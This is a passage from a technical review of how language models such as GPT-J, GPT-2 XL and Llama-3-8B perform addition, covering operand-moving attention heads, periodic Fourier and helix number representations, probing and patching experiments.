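The circuit's performance depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It reproduced all of the full model's correct answers when the prompt was "The sum of A and B is" or a direct question, but only 0.5 per cent when the same addition was about John's and Jane's cookies, and 0.1 per cent when it was a line of Python. The full model gets at least 99.8 per cent of both right. Mamidanna and colleagues suggest that the model needs further components to interpret such prompts.

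The transfer is also spread over more layers in older models. In Pythia and GPT-J, it could be delayed for only nine layers, and the last token then needed access to the others for seven or eight. Even so, these circuits reproduced only 62.0 and 64.7 per cent of the models' correct answers to two-number additions. All of these models represent each operand as a single token, and nobody has yet adapted the method to models such as Qwen and Gemma, which split numbers into digits.

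### What the individual components contribute

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used this circuit to test whether AI agents can work out what a circuit's components do. To have something to compare the agents' answers with, the team first determined the roles of ten components by hand, on 99 three-number sums that Llama-3-8B answers correctly:

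| Component | Role | Accuracy without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L16H21 | carries the first number | 19.2 |
| L15H13 | carries the second number | 37.4 |
| L15H3 | carries the third number | 74.7 |
| L15H31 | backup for the third number | 98.0 |
| L16H1 | further backup for the third number | no clear drop |
| MLP in layer 20 | builds features used later | 73.7 |
| MLP in layer 29 | redundant | 100 |
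| MLP in layer 31 | redundant | 99.0 |
| L26H3 | redundant | 100 |
| L28H18 | redundant | 100 |

Patching gives the clearest evidence that L16H21 carries the first number itself. When the team replaced the head's output with what it produced on a prompt with a different first number, the model switched to that prompt's answer 98.0 per cent of the time. The same experiment succeeded 47.5 per cent of the time for L15H13 and the second number, but only 2.0 per cent of the time for L15H3 and the third number, presumably because the backup heads were still delivering the original number.

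Ablating one head at a time would miss these backups. Removing L15H31 has almost no effect while L15H3 is working, but once L15H3 is off, removing L15H31 lowers accuracy from 74.7 to 41.4 per cent. Also removing L16H1 lowers it to 12.1 per cent.

The last four components in the table are misleading in the opposite way. A technique called the logit lens applies the model's output weights to an intermediate vector to show which tokens score highest. It ranks the correct answer among the top three or five tokens on 39 to 57 per cent of prompts when applied to the output of these four components, yet the model adds as well, or nearly as well, without any one of them. One agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Pro, often mistook such signals for causes and described only one of the ten components correctly. The best agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, got eight right.

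### When each piece becomes readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) trained probes on the last token of addition prompts, one for each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Even in early layers, a probe can classify the first number as larger than, smaller than or equal to the second. Its accuracy on two-digit sums peaks around layer 10, and the same probe is nearly perfect on four-digit sums by layer 14.

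Comparing two numbers requires information about both, so some of that information must reach the last token before layers 15 and 16. This is consistent with the results of Mamidanna and colleagues. Their averages erase any such early comparison, and Llama-3-8B can still add three numbers almost perfectly.

Information about the answer appears later. Probes for carries in the units, tens and hundreds columns start to improve around layer 14 and are close to perfect by layer 19. A probe for the sum improves sharply at layer 16 and also reaches nearly 100 per cent accuracy by layer 19, but its task was easy because the ten possible answers, such as 500 to 509, differed only in the last digit. Across all three-digit answers, probes for the individual digits become reliable only after about layer 28. With the logit lens, the correct answer first ranks top between layers 23 and 31.

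Yan describes this as a sequence of four stages, from recognising the structure of the problem to producing the answer. The probes support the order in which information becomes readable, but they do not show that the model uses the carries to compute the sum, especially since the carries and the sum become readable at about the same depth.

In GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, information can become readable well after it reaches the answer position. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) applied the logit lens after every attention block and every MLP. On sums with results up to 520, the first operand was the top token after at least one attention block in 49 per cent of prompts, and the second in 45 per cent, on average around layer 21. The plus sign appeared in almost every prompt, but only at layer 37, close to where the answer typically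 emerged, between layers 35 and 40.

Patching showed the information arriving much earlier. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in attention outputs from a prompt that differed only in one operand or in the operator, the effects were concentrated in layers 12 to 19. For the operator, a swap in layer 14 lowered the probability of the correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. The information that the operation was addition had therefore reached the last token more than 20 layers before the logit lens showed a "+". The lens detects information only when it is in a form that favours the matching output token, and producing the answer does not require the operator to be kept in that form.

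Baeumel and colleagues found that only one of the two operands appeared in the logit lens in 64 per cent of cases. They suggest that the model treats that operand as the argument of a function, while the other is present in some less explicit form and gradually turns into the result. But the missing operand may be in a form that the lens cannot detect. They also found that GPT-NeoX-20B gets at most 12 per cent of three-number problems right. In 62 per cent of these problems, no more than one operand appeared, which they take as a possible cause of the failures. Yet the model often gets two-number sums right when only one operand appears.

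Moving the operands to the last token is not enough to produce correct answers. The operands also reach the last token in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, but it got 8 per cent of sums right when all the numbers were below 100, and none of the larger ones. Baeumel and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL's attention blocks and MLPs behave alike at the last token, whereas in GPT-NeoX-20B the operands appear there only after attention blocks.

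### Whether arithmetic has its own circuit

These heads might fetch relevant words for any task, including grammar. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and three sizes of Qwen3. The question comes from neuroscience research on patients who can still do arithmetic despite severe grammatical impairments.

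They compared ten tasks. One asks for the answer to "2 * 1 + 3 =", another asks the same in words, and a third asks the model only to spell out the expression. The language tasks include choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet". For each task, the researchers built 500 pairs of prompts that differ in a detail that changes the answer, such as "keys" and "key". They then scored every connection between components:

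score = (sender's output on the original prompt − its output on the altered prompt) · (average gradient at the receiver)

The gradient measures how strongly a small change in the receiver's input would affect the preference for the right answer. Kisako and colleagues average it over several steps between the altered prompt and the original. The highest-scoring connections, for example the top 2.5 per cent, form the task's circuit.

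To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared connections by the number found in either circuit. They also ran each task with only another task's circuit working normally, because circuits that share few connections might still perform each other's tasks.

The models used similar circuits for the same arithmetic written in digits and in words, but different circuits for spelling out and calculating the same expression. Neither the arithmetic circuits nor the language circuits supported the other kind of task. This was true even of two tasks that both involved parsing, which were finding the first operation to perform in "6 + 2 * 5" and finding the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the models may process arithmetic and language through largely separate circuits.

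The result fits Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that transfer through the same two layers works for both "A + B =" and "The sum of A and B is". But the result concerns only connections between components, and two circuits can use the same attention head without sharing any of its connections. A head such as L16H21 might therefore also be used outside arithmetic.

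## Periodic number features, from GPT-2 to current models

The information that attention heads can bring to the answer position depends on how the model represents numbers. During training, language models reliably develop number vectors with patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers.

### Finding waves in the number vectors

Take the first of the 4,096 values in Llama-3-8B's vector for 0, then the first in the vector for 1, and so on up to 999. This gives a list of 1,000 values, which may contain waves. A Fourier transform measures how strongly the list contains a wave of each period. For dimension j of the vectors e(n) and a wave of period T, it computes two sums over all N numbers:

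C(j, T) = Σ e(n, j) × cos(2πn/T)

S(j, T) = Σ e(n, j) × sin(2πn/T)

If the values rise and fall in step with the wave, the products add up. Otherwise they mostly cancel. The power at period T combines the sums for all dimensions:

power(T) = (1/N) × Σ [ C(j, T)² + S(j, T)² ]

A period with much more power than its neighbours appears as a spike on a graph. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, whose tokenizer has a token for every number from 0 to 520.

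These periods come from decimal notation. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, and any pattern that depends only on the last digit is a sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which are 10 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number 17, for example, has these positions on three of the circles:

| Period | Remainder of 17 | Angle per step | Angle of 17 | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
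| 2 | 1 | 180° | 180° | (−1, 0) |
| 5 | 2 | 72° | 144° | (−0.809, 0.588) |
| 10 | 7 | 36° | 252° | (−0.309, −0.951) |

Periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit. For example, 17 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5, so its last digit must be 2 or 7, and because 17 is odd, the digit is 7. But 7, 27 and 517 have the same positions as 17 on the circles of period 2 and 5. To tell these numbers apart, the model also needs a feature that changes slowly as numbers get larger. On a circle of period 520, 17 is at 11.8° and 27 is at 18.7°, a small difference that is hard to read accurately.

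### Size and remainders in GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, adds badly without further training, so Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it on 27,400 sums of two numbers up to 260. The sums were worded in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:". After fine-tuning, the model got 99.74 per cent of unseen sums right.

The logit lens showed that between layers 20 and 30 the model's provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one. Applying the output weights separately to the output of each attention block and MLP showed that some raised the logits of all numbers near the answer, while others raised the logits of all numbers with the same remainder as the answer when divided by a particular number. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 raised those of numbers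 with the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 and 10.

A Fourier transform of these logits separates the two kinds of contribution. The slow waves, with periods above about 10, peak near 108. The fast ones peak at 98, 108, 118 and all other numbers ending in 8. The slow waves only need to be accurate to within about 5, because the fast ones already rule out 107 and 109. In this example, the five strongest waves were enough to pick out 108.

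To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the blocks' outputs. They replaced each output x with the nearest vector y for which

B F U y = 0

Here U turns the vector into logits for the number tokens, F turns the logits into waves, and B selects the waves to remove. Accuracy on unseen sums changed as follows:

| Filtered blocks | Slow waves removed (%) | Fast waves removed (%) |
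|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12 | 78.36 |
| MLP | 35.89 | 98.10 |
| Both | 5.94 | 27.08 |

The model's errors fit this account. With slow waves filtered out of the MLP outputs, the model was wrong by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the units digit was still right. With fast waves filtered out of the attention outputs, its errors were all smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its remainders. But the MLPs must also contribute to the remainders, since filtering fast waves from both MLPs and attention harmed performance far more than filtering them from attention alone.

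The filter removes only what the output weights would turn directly into those waves, so information about remainders in any other form passes through. The analysis also covers only the last token, so an attention block that favours numbers ending in 8 may have copied that result from an earlier token, where an MLP computed it. The experiment therefore shows which blocks deliver the remainders to the last token, but not which ones compute them. This is compatible with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that MLPs generate the result.

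### What pretraining contributes

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2 XL from random initial weights on the same sums. It reached 94.44 per cent accuracy, and neither its number vectors nor its logits had the spikes. Its predictions were never off by more than 2, as one would expect from a model that estimates the size of the answer without computing its remainder.

The smaller GPT-2, with 12 layers, did much worse when trained from scratch, with 53.95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers gave it GPT-2's pretrained token vectors, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, it got every test sum right in all five runs. The pretrained vectors clearly help with addition, but they also encode other information, such as the order of the numbers, so the experiment doesn't prove that the periodic features made the difference.

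Fine-tuning might have created the mechanism in GPT-2 XL. To check this, Zhou and colleagues examined GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving each four solved examples in the prompt. Both models' logits had the same short periods, though the researchers did not report filtering experiments on them. Of GPT-J's wrong answers, 93 per cent were off by a multiple of 10, as were 73 per cent of Phi-2's and all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals outsiders can't examine. This error pattern is not conclusive evidence of the same mechanism, because a model that added column by column and dropped a carry into the tens would also be wrong by exactly 10.

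### One circle per digit

Levy and Geva (2025), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that models represent each decimal digit on a separate circle. The number 17, read as 017, would then have its hundreds digit at 0°, its tens digit at 36° and its units digit at 252°.

When Llama-3-8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80 per cent of its wrong answers were off in only one digit, often not the units digit. It was also about as likely to make a mistake comparing 121 with 171 as comparing numbers one apart. These errors suggest that the model does not store each number as a single quantity with some noise. If it did, its wrong answers should be close to the right ones, and numbers one apart should be the hardest to compare.

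Levy and Geva then trained probes on 1,800 numbers to find the circles, and tested them on 200 others. Averaged over layers, the probes recovered every base-10 digit of 91 per cent of the test numbers in Llama-3-8B and 92 per cent in Mistral-7B, which receives numbers one digit at a time. Probes for base-5 digits recovered 67 and 72 per cent, and those for other bases recovered at most 16 per cent. Probes for a single circle representing the whole value, from 0 to 2,000, recovered less than 1 per cent.

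Levy and Geva gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and rotated one digit's circle by 180° in layer 3. Rotating the tens circle should change the 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the digit, and a close number, such as one with the changed digit off by one, in about half. Editing the number along a straight direction succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. So the circles affect the answer, but the edit usually didn't produce the intended number, even though they had amplified it 19-fold, about as far as they could while the model still answered with a number. They say the model may also represent the number in other ways.

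Digit circles are also hard to distinguish from ordinary Fourier features. On a digit circle for the tens, the numbers from 10 to 19 share one position, whereas on a smooth circle of period 100 each number is 3.6° further round than the last. But if a probe turns the smooth circle back by 16.2°, every number is nearest to the position of its tens digit. This works only if there is little noise, because numbers such as 19 and 20 are then only 1.8° from the boundary. Turning the smooth circle by 180° adds or subtracts 50, so it can also change 375 to 325. The results therefore support periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 but do not show that the model stores discrete digits.

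### A straight line for size

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, argue for a simpler description, in which a number's vector moves along one direction as the number grows. They trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of the operands in addition problems with 2- to 10-digit numbers. In LLaMA-2 and Mistral-7B, the predictions correlated closely with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1 per cent of them.

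The close correlation is easy to achieve on these data because, with equal numbers of examples for each length, a probe that used only a number's digit count would explain about 99 per cent of the variation in its logarithm. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe's predictions depended mostly on length. They became much more accurate by layer 10, so the model represents size more finely than by digit count alone, though not precisely enough for exact arithmetic.

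In one of two interventions on Mistral-7B, Zhu and colleagues added the probe's direction to the vector at the last token in layers 14 to 19. The model's answer increased, by any amount, in 73 per cent of cases. For 2936 + 3519, which is 6455, the altered model answered 12515.

The other intervention fits the digit account better. It replaced the layer 8 vector at a single digit of "5678 + 1234" with the corresponding vector from a run in which the first number was 9999. Replacing the vector at the 6 gave 7212, which is 5978 + 1234, and replacing the one at the 8 gave 6913, which is 5679 + 1234. A probe could read the value of the number up to that point from each digit's vector, but the calculation used only the digit itself.

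A straight direction for size and circles for remainders can exist side by side, and Kantamneni and Tegmark combine them in a helix. Using many waves at once also explains why probes with one direction or one circle recover so few exact values. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, built a probe with the form

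score = (W₂ S)ᵀ (W₁ x)

Here x is the number's vector, S is a fixed table of sine and cosine waves, and W₁ and W₂ are learned in training. The probe scores every number from 0 to 999 and picks the one with the highest score. It identified numbers it had not been trained on with near-perfect accuracy in most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models tested, and always did better than linear probes. Its accuracy was zero when the researchers shuffled the vectors among the numbers.

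In the smallest Llama 3 model tested, the probe decoded four numbers incorrectly: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four vectors to fit the general pattern, the error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6 to 13.0 per cent. This is a small experiment, but it suggests that the model's arithmetic uses the pattern. However, a model can add without it. OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05 per cent of additions wrong, although its number vectors have little wave-like structure.

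The waves also persist beyond the first layer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) found that eight models had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number vectors. They also probed six models on numbers in ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In most layers, a probe made of sine waves identified more than 90 per cent of numbers it had not seen in training. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, a probe trained on one layer also worked on most other layers, but not the first or last. Probes trained only on arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary sentences, which is a reason for caution about the many studies that use only such prompts.

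### Spikes without usable remainders

*Convergent Evolution* reports that the Fourier transform of number vectors has spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers from GPT-2 to Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3. The same spikes appear in language models with other architectures, such as Mamba and xLSTM, and in GloVe and FastText, older methods that give each word a fixed vector. They appear even without a model, when each number's vector is replaced by the number's frequency in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. That frequency does not help find a number's remainder.

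The paper therefore distinguishes spectral convergence, in which different systems develop the same spikes, from geometric convergence, in which a linear classifier can also read a number's remainder from its vector. Accuracy on the second test needs correcting for guesswork, since a guess is right half the time for remainders modulo 2 but a tenth of the time modulo 10. The measure is Cohen's kappa:

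κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

It is 0 for guessing and 1, or 100 per cent, for a perfect classifier. *Convergent Evolution* proves that periodic power is necessary for a linear classifier to beat guessing, but not sufficient. The proof gives each number a single value:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

The last term counts the complete groups of T below n. With T = 10, A = 5 and B = 0.03, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 become 35, 35.03 and 35.06, while 18 becomes 40.03. Numbers with the same last digit form tight groups that are easy to separate. Raising B to 31 turns 7, 17 and 27 into 35, 66 and 97, and turns 18 and 20 into 71 and 62. Numbers ending in 7 are then scattered among the rest, and a linear classifier does little better than guessing. The power at period 10 and its harmonics depends only on A, so it is the same in both cases.

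The same thing happens in trained networks. The paper compares models with about 300 million parameters, trained on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, had more power at period 10 than a transformer, but its κ was close to zero. Its vectors for numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups for different last digits overlapped.

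Changes to the data, architecture or optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights in training) left the spikes in place but had large effects on κ for remainders modulo 10:

| Model or change to the training data | κ (%) |
|---|---|
| Transformer, Muon optimizer, ordinary text | 85.4 |
| – at most 8 number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| – text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| – only one number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
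| – windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| – number sequences swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| – every number replaced at random, same frequencies | about 0 |
| Transformer, AdamW optimizer | 72.1 |
| Mamba-2, AdamW / Muon | 80.1 / 76.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet, AdamW / Muon | 69.7 / 77.8 |
| LSTM | about 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 39 |
| word2vec (word vectors) | 29.3 |

The words around a number matter a great deal, since swapping in number sequences from other documents did more harm than hiding all the other numbers. Having several numbers together also helps. Neither optimizer was better for every architecture. Residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input as in a transformer, gave the LSTM part of the missing structure.

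Models trained only on addition can learn readable remainders by another route. As the paper's comparison of tokenizers on six-digit addition showed, this depends on whether the tokenizer splits long numbers. With three-digit tokens, each token of the answer is a sum modulo 1,000:

answer token = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

For example, 456 + 789 is 1,245, so the answer token is 245 and the 1 carries. On nine-digit sums, κ was nearly perfect with both optimizers. Sums that fit in a single token never wrap around, so predicting them doesn't require the model to learn remainders. This probably explains why Zhou and colleagues found no spikes in the GPT-2 XL they trained from scratch, in which every number was a single token.

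The number base also affects whether models learn these features. Models trained on six-digit addition in base 15 learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they learned neither regular spikes nor readable remainders. *Convergent Evolution* attributes this difference to factorisation. Addition modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and 5, and addition modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and 5, but addition modulo 16 does not split this way because 16 is a power of 2.

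All eight large pretrained models that the paper examines, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, pass the stricter test, with κ above 98 per cent for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. They include GPT-2 XL, so the model that Zhou and colleagues started from had usable remainders as well as spikes. Remainders modulo 7, which the last digit does not help to determine, were unreadable or nearly so in seven of the models, but κ reached 84.4 per cent in DeepSeek-V3.

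## GPT-J: adding two-digit numbers on a helix

A model that has usable remainders for 36 and 59 still needs a way to compute 95 from them. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to trace that whole calculation in GPT-J. They conclude that GPT-J adds using a version of the Clock algorithm, extended to also track the size of the numbers.

GPT-J correctly answers about 80 per cent of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and Llama-3.1-8B answers 98 per cent, though Llama's prompt had a different introductory sentence. Both models, like Pythia-6.9B, do worse when the operands are large. The researchers concentrated on GPT-J, despite Llama's better results, because its neurons are easier to interpret. A GPT-J neuron takes one weighted sum of the values in the residual stream and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. Llama uses a gated MLP, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums, applies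 a nonlinear function to one and multiplies the result by the other.

### The formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark started by analyzing GPT-J's vectors for the numbers 0 to 360 after layer 0. A Fourier transform showed spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, as Zhou and colleagues had found in other models. Up to 99, a number's position along the direction in which the vectors varied most also changed almost linearly with its size. This linear pattern broke sharply at 100, which suggests that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently.

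A point that circles while moving steadily forward traces a helix. The proposed formula has four circles that share one forward direction:

vector at a = C × B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

B(a) is a list of nine values that depend only on the number. C is a matrix with nine columns, each of which is a direction in the 4,096-dimensional residual stream. The first value, a, gives the number's size. Each cosine and sine pair then gives its position on one circle. The circles of period 2, 5 and 10 give the remainders after division by those numbers, and on the circle of period 100, the numbers from 0 to 99 go round exactly once. (The sine for period 2 is zero for every whole number, so only eight of the nine values do any work.)

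For 36 + 59, the entries are:

| Part of the helix | 36 | 59 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight direction | 36 | 59 | 95 |
| Period 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° |
| Period 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° |
| Period 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° |
| Period 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° |

In every row, the entry for 95 is the sum of the other two, minus a full turn where the total reaches 360°. A model that can add within each row can therefore construct the helix of the answer. The straight direction requires only ordinary addition, while the circles require something like the Clock's trigonometric identities.

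All four circles repeat after 100, so 95 and 195 have the same position on each of them. Nearly half of the 10,000 sums are 100 or more, and in this formula only the straight direction distinguishes each of those answers from the number 100 below it.

The researchers used some judgement in choosing the periods. The Fourier transform showed many slow waves, and they chose period 100 partly because it was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spike at period 2 appeared when they analysed the numbers 0 to 359 but not when they added one more number, so they treat the Fourier analysis as preliminary and rely on interventions to show which periods matter.

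### Testing whether GPT-J uses the helix

The vector at the first operand cannot depend on anything later in the prompt, so each layer has 100 such vectors, one for each number. Kantamneni and Tegmark re-expressed them with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They kept 100 directions, enough to preserve essentially all the information in the 100 vectors. They then used linear regression to find the best nine coefficients for each direction, and reversed the PCA to turn these coefficients into the matrix C.

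The test is activation patching, with C × B(36) as the transplanted vector. For comparison, the researchers also patched in four other vectors:

- the real vector at "36", which sets the standard;
- the real vector reduced to its first nine principal components;
- a circle fit, which is the helix without the straight direction;
- a polynomial fit, which uses a, a² and so on up to a⁹ in place of the waves.

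They repeated this for five other tasks. The table gives the average rise in the right answer's logit at whichever layer it was largest:

| Task | Helix | Circle | Polynomial | PCA | Real vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 7.21 | 6.83 | 3.09 | 6.13 | 8.34 |
| a − 23 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 2.93 | 6.16 | 7.45 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 4.55 | 4.25 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 5.48 |
| a × 1.5 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 4.84 | 6.65 | 7.86 |
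| a mod 2 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 4.56 | 4.34 | 2.98 | 4.77 | 6.70 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86 per cent of the real vector's effect, compared with 73 per cent for PCA. PCA keeps whatever varies most among the vectors, whether or not the model uses it, so the helix seems to capture something closer to what the model uses for addition. The circle does almost as well as the helix. The sine of period 100 is positive for numbers below 50 and negative for those above, so it correlates strongly with a (about −0.78), and the circle fit alone can probably supply much of the information about size.

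The helix does worse than PCA on division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. On the first two, the waves also have little or no advantage over a polynomial. The equation is an odd case because it requires no calculation, since x is equal to a. GPT-J's number vectors must contain something that the helix leaves out and that is useful for repeating a number. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the vectors may have further structure but remain confident about addition.

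They ran several controls that support this. A helix fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers still beat PCA on the other 20 per cent. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the helix had no effect on the answer, so the formula is not flexible enough to fit an arbitrary arrangement of vectors. Removing the helix's directions from the residual stream did about as much damage as removing the whole vector. They also fitted a simpler helix, with only the period of 100, to the numbers that do not end in 3 and checked where the missing numbers fell. The vector for 93, for example, landed between those for 89 and 95.

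All the patching experiments used only sums that the model answers correctly. They show what GPT-J uses when it succeeds.

### From two helices to the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents each operand as a helix at the operand's own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with a little help from attention, turn them into the helix of the sum.
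4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads convert that helix into logits.

To find the components involved, they measured two effects of patching each component at the last token. A component's total effect (TE) is the rise in the correct answer's logit when its output from the original run replaces its output in the corrupted run. Its direct effect (DE) is the rise when the same replacement can affect the logits directly but cannot change any later component. If DE is small compared with TE, the component affects the answer mainly through later components.

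GPT-J has 448 attention heads, 16 in each layer. Patching 20 of them together achieved 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching them all. To classify the 20, the researchers replaced each head's output with a fit made from the helices of the operands, written helix(a, b), from the helix of the sum, or from all three. They then calculated two scores:

operand score = (1 − DE/TE) × effect of helix(a, b) / effect of helix(a, b, a+b)

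answer score = DE/TE × effect of helix(a+b) / effect of helix(a, b, a+b)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head has a TE of 1 and a DE of 0.1, and that the operand helices alone recover 95 per cent of what all three recover. Its operand score is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86, so it probably carries operands. The four heads that scored low on both measures went into a mixed category:

| Type | Number | Layers | Attends to | Output |
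|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operand heads | 11 | 9–14, but two in 16 and 18 | the operands | operand helices, mainly for later MLPs |
| Mixed heads | 4 | 15–18 | the operands and the last token | all three helices, for later MLPs |
| Answer heads | 5 | 24–26, but one in 19 | the last token | helix of the sum, for the logits |

When the researchers limited each of the 20 heads to the output expected of its type, the heads kept almost 80 per cent of their combined effect. The layers are also consistent with Mamidanna and colleagues' finding that GPT-J can delay this transfer for about nine layers.

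Zhou and colleagues left open which components of GPT-2 XL compute the remainders that attention delivers. The answer heads in GPT-J help settle this question. They attend to the last token itself and get most of their input from earlier MLPs at that position, so they pass on a result rather than produce it. Among the attention heads, only the four mixed ones could help create the sum.

The MLPs matter more. Patching 11 of the 28, in layers 14, 16 to 23, 26 and 27, achieved 95 per cent of the effect of patching them all. From layer 14 to layer 18, the helix of the sum fits the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and most of their effect on the logits is indirect. From layer 19, the fit worsens and more of the effect on the logits is direct. Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that the earlier MLPs build the helix of the sum and the later ones translate it into an answer.

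The vector at "=" fits this account. At some layers, patching in only the nine-term helix of the sum raised the correct answer's logit more than patching in 27 principal components of the actual vector.

### Neurons as periodic functions

To see what produces these MLP outputs, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined individual neurons. Patching all of GPT-J's roughly 459,000 neurons would have taken too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient and selected the 4,587 neurons (1 per cent) with the largest estimated effects. When they mean-ablated all the other neurons, GPT-J could still complete 80 per cent of the prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the selected neurons belong to the 11 important MLPs.

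For each neuron, they looked at the preactivation, the weighted sum of the residual stream before the neuron applies its curve. Across all the sums, this value rises and falls in regular patterns, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. They described it with the formula

N(a, b) = Σ over t = a, b, a+b of [ c(t) × t + Σ over T = 2, 5, 10, 100 of c(T, t) × cos(2π(t − d(T, t))/T) ]

Each c sets the strength of a term, and each d sets the number at which a wave peaks. If the only large term in a neuron's formula had t = a+b, T = 10 and d = 5, the preactivation would be highest when the sum ends in 5, as in 36 + 59. Each neuron's formula has 27 adjustable values to describe its preactivations on 10,000 addition problems.

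The researchers then replaced the real preactivations with these formulas, again with all other neurons mean-ablated. The model kept roughly 75 per cent of the accuracy it had with the real values, so the formulas capture most, but not all, of what these neurons respond to. They are more accurate for the neurons with the largest effects.

The neurons change at the same depth as the MLPs. Up to layer 18, their formulas depend mainly on the separate operands. From layer 19, they depend more on a+b, and the neurons have more direct influence on the logits. About 700 neurons account for 80 per cent of the direct effect, and 84 per cent of these neurons are in the later layers. They raise and lower the logits of number tokens in periodic patterns, often with the same period as their input. Some patterns have a period of 200, which the formula doesn't include. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that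 this period may help separate answers below 100 from those above, which the four circles cannot do.

### Why a straight line is not enough

If GPT-J has a direction that represents a number's size, it could in principle add 36 and 59 by moving 36 steps along that direction and then 59 more. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that it uses circles because that direction is too imprecise.

To test this, they fitted a line to the number vectors after layer 0, using the first 50 principal components. The line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.997). They then added the positions of two numbers on the line and counted the result as correct if the closest position on the line was that of the true sum. For sums below 100, this worked less than 20 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

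A rough calculation shows why such a good fit fails. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the unexplained 0.3 per cent of variance corresponds to a typical error of about 1.6 in each number. If the errors in the two operands and the answer are independent, they combine to a typical error of about 2.7. Identifying the right sum requires a combined error within about 0.5, which happens roughly one time in seven.

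Circles with short periods tolerate much more noise than circles with long periods. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, but they are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and opposite each other on the circle of period 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the same explanation for Llama-3.1-8B, where the parity circle helps to distinguish 17 from 16 and 18. It also calls the purpose of the smaller circles "something of an open question". The comparison in GPT-J is only preliminary evidence, since it is between one line in one layer and an entire model, and later layers might represent size more precisely.

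### Errors of exactly ten

A little more than half of GPT-J's wrong answers to sums are numbers. Of these, 45.7 per cent are 10 too low and 27.9 per cent are 10 too high. A lost carry would make an answer 10 too low, but only in sums whose units digits add up to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that such sums were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than among the other errors, which is good evidence that lost carries don't explain those answers.

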